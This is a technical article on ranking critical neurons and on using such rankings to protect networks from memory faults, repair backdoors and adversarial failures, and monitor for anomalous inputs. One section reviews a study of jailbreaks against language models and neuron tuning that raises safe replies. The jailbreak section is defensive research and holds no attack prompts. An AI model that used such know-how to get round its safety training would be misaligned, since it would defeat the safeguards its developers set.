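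The control groups also provide a simple significance test. If the listed units do more damage than all 99 control groups, the chance of that happening by luck is 1%. With three controls, as in the refusal test, the chance is 25% for each kind of request, but the differences are large and consistent across all five kinds, so luck is unlikely to explain them. Matching for activity is important because very active units tend to do more damage when removed. If no other unit in the layer is nearly as active as a listed unit, no fair control exists, and replacing the unit's activation with the average is a better test than setting it to zero.

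Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues test individual units in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They weaken or remove a unit's outgoing connections, measure the change in the output on many images of a class, and use a t-test to decide whether the average change differs from zero. When they repeated this 1,000 times with connections weakened by different amounts, 98 to 100% of the units they found appeared every time. But they test each unit at a 5% significance level, so about 50 out of 1,000 irrelevant units would pass by chance. With many inputs, even a trivial effect can be statistically significant. It's therefore better to correct for the number of tests and report the size of each effect.

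It also matters whether ablation lowers or raises performance. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) compares rankings by masking the top 1% of neurons in two vision-language models. Masking the neurons ranked highest by the paper's own method lowered performance by an average of 18% in one model and 22% in the other. Masking those ranked highest by a rival method improved performance on reading text in images and answering questions about images. If ablating a frequent unit improves the results, the unit may be causing errors, and protecting it would be a mistake.

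The protocol should include other tasks because units rarely serve only one purpose. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the top 30% of GPT-2's neurons for positive and negative film reviews and found that more than 60% of them were the same. Masking neurons for one concept harmed others. Intervening only when a neuron's activation was in the range typical of the target concept reduced this harm by up to 25 percentage points. The same approach could help determine whether a frequent unit is involved in a specific failure or in everything the network does.

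The full protocol takes roughly 60,000 to 100,000 runs, depending on the number of groups tested, compared with 100 million for ablating every unit on 10,000 inputs. Many of the protocol's runs test rarely counted units, which no study described here tested as a separate group. If none of the 300 rarely counted units tested has a large effect, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all rarely counted units do. The network has about 9,900 such units, so almost 100 of them could still be important, five times as many as the list contains.

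## Using the list to protect, repair or monitor a network

A list that misses 100 important units can still be useful for some purposes. Engineers can use it to decide which parts of a network to shield from memory faults, developers can use it to decide which parts to change, and operators can watch the listed units for signs of an unusual input. A mistake in the list that does little harm in one of these uses can be serious in another.

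### Protecting a network against memory faults

Hardware faults are the easiest failures to test a list of vulnerable units against, because engineers can cause them on purpose. In fault injection, they flip a bit in a stored weight or force a unit to a wrong value, then count the wrong answers that follow. This directly measures how vulnerable that weight or unit is to that fault.

One can then score a list *S* by the share of the total damage it covers:

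$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{\sum_{u \in S} p_u V_u}{\sum_{u} p_u V_u}$$

Here $p_u$ is the probability of a fault in unit *u*, and $V_u$ is the share of inputs that the network gets wrong because of that fault. The formula assumes that faults are rare enough to occur one at a time. In the small network from the first section, B and D have the highest path frequencies. If faults set units to zero and are equally likely in A to E, a list of B and D covers all the damage on the four inputs. If faults push units up to 100 instead, only a fault in C causes damage, so the same list covers none of it.

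Injecting every possible fault usually takes too long. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so injecting one fault into each weight and testing it on a single image would take about 60 million runs. Computing relevance scores for all the weights takes only one forward and one backward pass. In 2018, Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid used relevance averaged over many inputs to predict which neurons were sensitive to hardware errors, and checked the predictions by simulating faults.

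*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) applies the idea to individual weights. The method scores the weights by layer-wise relevance propagation and stores three copies of the top 1%. When the network runs, a majority vote among the copies determines each weight's value, so a fault in one copy does not change it.

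Injecting faults into the top-ranked weights reduced accuracy fastest when the weights were ranked by relevance, more slowly when they were ranked by size, and slowest when they were chosen at random. When the most relevant 1% of weights were triplicated to protect against faults, AlexNet's accuracy on handwritten digits fell by at most 2%. When the largest 1% were triplicated instead, accuracy dropped below 30%, and triplicating a random 1% did even worse.

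They also measured how much extra memory each method needed to limit the accuracy loss to 5% at a fault rate of 1 in 10,000:

| Weights tripled | AlexNet (242 MB) | VGG16 (522 MB) |
|---|---|---|
| All | +200% | +200% |
| Largest | +21% | +16% |
| Most relevant | +1% | +1% |

Storing a weight three times adds two copies, so 1% more memory is enough to do this for only 0.5% of the weights, and 21% more is enough for 10.5%. The actual overhead is probably higher, because the system also has to store which weights have copies.

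These gains are hard to interpret because the paper describes the injected faults in two ways. In its pseudocode, faults hit only the listed weights. If the most relevant weights received the faults in every comparison, only the relevance-based list would cover them, and its advantage would be built into the test. For the memory comparison, the paper describes the faults as random. Then about 99 of every 100 faults would miss a list containing 1% of the weights, so accuracy could stay high only if those faults did almost no harm.

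How well relevance predicts the damage from a bit flip depends on which bit flips. The pseudocode flips bit 29 of a 32-bit number, which is part of the exponent. For practically all weights smaller than 2, this divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, so a weight of 0.05 becomes almost exactly zero. This is effectively the same as ablating the weight, so relevance should predict the result fairly well. Flipping bit 30 would turn 0.05 into about 1.7 × 10³⁷, which could ruin the output even if the weight had hardly mattered before.

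The ranking should therefore fit the fault. If a fault changes the weight between units *i* and *k* by $\Delta w$, the output changes by roughly

$$\Delta\Phi \approx a_i \, \Delta w \, g_k$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of *i* and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the sum going into *k*. If the fault sets the weight to zero, $\Delta w$ is −*w*, and the size of the change is close to the weight's contribution. But many networks store weights as 8-bit integers, and flipping the top bit of such an integer changes it by 128 steps whatever its value. The weight's own size then drops out, and the analyst should rank weights by $a_i g_k$.

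For example, suppose each step is 0.01 and both gradients are 1. A weight of 0.5 with an input of 2 contributes 1, and a weight of 0.01 with an input of 10 contributes 0.1. Flipping the top bit changes either weight by 1.28, which changes the first sum by 2.56 and the second by 12.8, so the flip has five times the effect on the second sum even though the second weight contributes a tenth as much.

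### Repairing the listed neurons

Copying a weight unnecessarily wastes memory but doesn't change the network's answers. Repairing a wrongly listed unit can do harm, because repair changes how the unit behaves.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, introduce a method called INNER. It uses an interpretability technique called a model probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to an unwanted behaviour. It then optimises the neurons it has identified. Chen and colleagues tested it on ordinary mistakes, adversarial images and backdoors. (A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a network give an answer chosen by the attacker.)

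Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, reran INNER as a baseline for their own method, SHARPEN. These are the relative changes after INNER's repair:

| Network | Failure | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | Backdoors, average of three | −90.4% | −8.0% |
| VGG16 | Backdoors, average of three | −80.5% | −5.1% |
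| VGG13 | Adversarial images | −72.2% | −0.1% |
| ResNet18 | Adversarial images | −99.5% | −10.2% |

VGG13's accuracy started at about 86%, so a relative loss of 8% is about seven percentage points. The table leaves out the backdoors in ResNet18. For one of them, the paper reports that INNER raised accuracy by 19.86% from 86.89%, which would put it above 100%.

The figures for adversarial images may also be too optimistic. Sun and colleagues collected images that had fooled the original network, used some to repair it and tested the repaired network on the rest. A new attack aimed at the repaired network could still succeed.

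Chen and colleagues offer indirect evidence that INNER finds the right neurons, since other repair methods worked better when they used its list. Editing random neurons is a more direct check, and Sun and colleagues did this for SHARPEN's list, though not for INNER's. SHARPEN ranks neurons by how much their approximate Shapley values differ between normal and faulty behaviour, then searches for better weights without using gradients. This is how much the unwanted behaviour changed when SHARPEN edited different neurons:

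| Failure | Top-ranked | Random | Bottom-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, VGG13 | −99.12% | −0.51% | −0.05% |
| Adversarial images, VGG13 | −95.00% | −0.48% | −0.66% |
| Unequal income predictions by race | −90.80% | −36.36% | −16.67% |

For the backdoor and the adversarial images, the choice of neurons accounted for almost all of the improvement. For the income predictions, random neurons achieved 40% of the improvement, so a large part of the gain came from the optimiser rather than the list.

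The backdoor result has a practical problem. In the paper's main example, SHARPEN finds the neurons by comparing the attacked network with a clean version from before the attack, but anyone who had the clean version could use that instead.

One can also score a list of suspected backdoor neurons against a known answer, as fault injection allows for memory faults. *BDefects4NN* (2024) provides 1,654 networks with backdoors in labelled neurons. Six methods for locating the neurons and two repair techniques had limited success on these networks. Good results on a few backdoored networks therefore don't imply that a method finds the responsible neurons in general.

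### Changing activations instead of weights

In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) change a network's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. For each input, they record every active unit and its connections in an "inference provenance graph". They use no path cut-off, so a unit's frequency is the share of inputs on which it is active. They calculate this frequency separately for clean and adversarial inputs.

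Units active only on adversarial inputs go directly onto the list, and the repair sets them to zero. To find others, Ben Hmida and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the graphs of clean and adversarial inputs, which it does with 99% accuracy. They then use attribution to find the units its decisions depend on. These units are only candidates, because a unit can be useful for recognising an attack without causing the wrong answer.

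For the candidates, the repair moves the activation *a* towards a typical value *r* from clean inputs:

$$a' = a - \alpha (a - r)$$

The best setting was α = 1, which replaces the activation with *r*, except on inputs where the activation is too far above *r*. This closely resembles mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average. If clean accuracy stays high, it apparently didn't depend on the variation in those units.

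Ben Hmida and colleagues then try out the changes. They discard any that cost more clean accuracy than they gain under attack, and combine the rest in the order that works best. Some of the results are:

| Network | Attack | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | One-step (FGSM) | 5.9% → 73.1% | 97.7% → 97.1% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | One-step (FGSM) | 11.1% → 64.7% | 87.9% → 84.5% |
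| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Multi-step (PGD) | 3.1% → 63.3% | 87.9% → 84.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | Without access to the network (Square) | 4.1% → 37.6% | 87.9% → 85.2% |
| Malware classifier | Altered features | 52.6% → 87.9% | 95.4% → 95.0% |

On ResNet18, the repair ran only on inputs that a separate detector flagged as adversarial. This limits the damage to clean accuracy, but it does nothing against attacks that the detector misses. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 30% of its range, which is easily visible in a photograph. Subtler attacks might leave clearer differences in fewer units.

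Ben Hmida and colleagues report no test with random units. That test is especially important because the trial stage keeps only changes that help, so even a random list might produce some improvement.

A repair for one attack can make another attack more effective. In the digit classifier, a repair designed for an attack called SPSA raised accuracy under that attack to 87.5%, but it lowered accuracy under two other attacks, from 40.6% to 25.2% and from 38.4% to 27.6%. Anyone who tested only clean images and SPSA would have missed these drops.

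### Tuning neurons in language models

A similar conflict can arise in language models. *Neuronal Insights into LLM Attacks* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety training. Existing gradient-based methods need a fixed correct output to attribute, and an open-ended reply doesn't have one, so the paper introduces a gradient score based on similarity.

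Targeted Neuron Tuning tunes only the neurons identified for specific attacks, because tuning "interference" neurons indiscriminately hinders safety training. The study also found "universal" neurons, which several types of attack exploit. The method raised the share of safe replies above 90%, and in some cases close to 100%, while the models kept their general abilities.

When counting paths to find universal neurons, one should average each neuron's frequency across attack types, as with uneven classes, so that the most common type doesn't dominate.

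Path frequency alone can't identify interference neurons, because they may appear on paths just as often as neurons that are useful to tune. Finding them requires training the model with and without the suspected neurons and comparing the results. Tuning universal neurons also requires testing the model on harmless requests. Li and colleagues found that most of the neurons that appeared on every one of their safety lists were general-purpose, and tuning those could affect much more than safety.

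### Monitoring for unusual inputs

Monitoring leaves the network unchanged and raises an alarm when an input produces an unusual pattern in the chosen units. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks*, using paths with one neuron per layer. They tested the method on adversarial images, pictures from unrelated datasets, random noise and "fooling images", meaningless pictures designed to make a network confidently name a class.

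To find a path for a class, Zhao and colleagues start with random neurons and try replacing one at a time, keeping a replacement if the new path detects more anomalies from a set of examples. They make 5,000 attempts per path and build 21 paths for each class. For each path, a simple classifier learns the range of activation values on normal images. The 21 classifiers then vote on each new image. The alarm threshold for each class is set so that 95% of normal images pass.

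They compared this with the effective paths of Qiu and colleagues, which detect an anomaly by measuring how much its path resembles the usual path for the predicted class. They also took random neurons from the effective paths and monitored their activation values in the same way as for their own paths. These are the shares of fooling images that each method caught:

| Network | Similarity to effective path | Values on neurons from effective paths | Values on selected paths |
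|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 8.47% | 100% | 98.77% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet44, CIFAR-10 | 0.08% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG16, house numbers | 2.99% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet20, house numbers | 0.18% | 100% | 100% |

Path similarity was worse than chance in four of the five networks, since random alarms on 5% of images would have caught 5% of the fooling images. Zhao and colleagues explain that an effective path contains the neurons that support the predicted class. If the network is very confident in its answer, those neurons are largely the usual ones, even if the picture is meaningless.

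The middle column shows that the problem was recording only whether each neuron was on the path, which discarded the neurons' unusual activation values. Path counts discard activation values too, so although they can help to decide which neurons to monitor, the monitor should record the values.

How much selecting neurons helps depends on which attacks are in the examples used to select them. When the examples included all the types of attack, the selected paths caught 85.0% of the adversarial images made by CW, a strong attack, on ResNet44. When they included only a one-step attack, the selected paths caught 30.9%, slightly less than the 33.2% caught using random neurons from effective paths. Selection generalised better to PGD, which is more like the one-step attack. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the selected paths caught 72.1% of PGD images, compared with 46.0% for the random neurons.

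### Choosing the list cut-off by the cost of mistakes

The uses differ in what happens when the list is wrong:

| Use | A vulnerable unit is missing | A harmless unit is on the list | Suitable list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against faults | Its faults can still cause errors | Wasted memory or computation | As long as the budget allows |
| Repair or tuning | The failure may remain | Normal behaviour may get worse | Short, with every edit tested |
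| Monitoring | Some anomalies may go unnoticed | A little more computation and noise | Long enough for detection to level off |

Suppose listing a vulnerable unit brings a net benefit *b*, and listing a harmless one costs *c*. If a unit has a probability *q* of being vulnerable, it is worth listing when *qb* is greater than (1 − *q*)*c*, which means

$$q > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

If the benefit of protecting a vulnerable unit is 19 times the loss from a wasted copy, an engineer should list every unit with at least a 5% chance of being vulnerable. If editing a harmless unit does three times as much damage as a correct edit does good, the cut-off for repair is 75%.

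A path frequency of 75% doesn't mean that a unit has a 75% chance of being vulnerable. To convert ranks into probabilities, one can take a random sample of units from each part of the ranking and test them with the failure in question, as in the previous section's protocol. Suppose this gives the following estimates for a network of 1,000 equally large units:

| Rank | Share vulnerable | Vulnerable units |
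|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 90% | 18 |
| 21–100 | 40% | 32 |
| 101–300 | 8% | 16 |
| 301–1,000 | 1% | 7 |

The 5% cut-off suits protection because its list of 300 units includes 66 of the 73 vulnerable ones. The 75% cut-off suits repair because 18 of the 20 units on its list are vulnerable. Protecting only the units on the short list would leave 55 vulnerable units unprotected, and repairing every unit on the long list would mean editing 234 that are not vulnerable.

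Tripling 300 of the 1,000 units would add 60% to the memory, which may be too much. With a limit of 10%, the engineer could triple 50 units, including about 30 of the vulnerable ones. If units differ in size or in how much damage their faults do, the engineer should rank them by the damage prevented per byte.

The formula is only a starting point for repair, because edits can interact. Sun and colleagues varied the number of neurons that SHARPEN edited to remove a backdoor from VGG13. Editing 20 neurons gave the best balance between removing the backdoor and keeping clean accuracy. Editing fewer missed some neurons that the repair needed, while editing more made it harder to find good weights. It's therefore best to lengthen a repair list gradually and test all the edits together each time, including against failures that the repair wasn't designed for.

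In monitoring, an extra neuron does little harm, so the exact list cut-off matters less. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the improvement in detection came from going from one path to three, and that detection had levelled off by 21. The alarm threshold matters much more. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an anomaly, and a monitor catches 98% of anomalies but flags 5% of normal inputs. Out of 100,000 inputs, it will catch 98 of the 100 anomalies and raise 4,995 false alarms, so about 2% of its alarms will be real. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% would cut false alarms to about 100, and about a third of all alarms would then be real even if the monitor caught only half of the anomalies.
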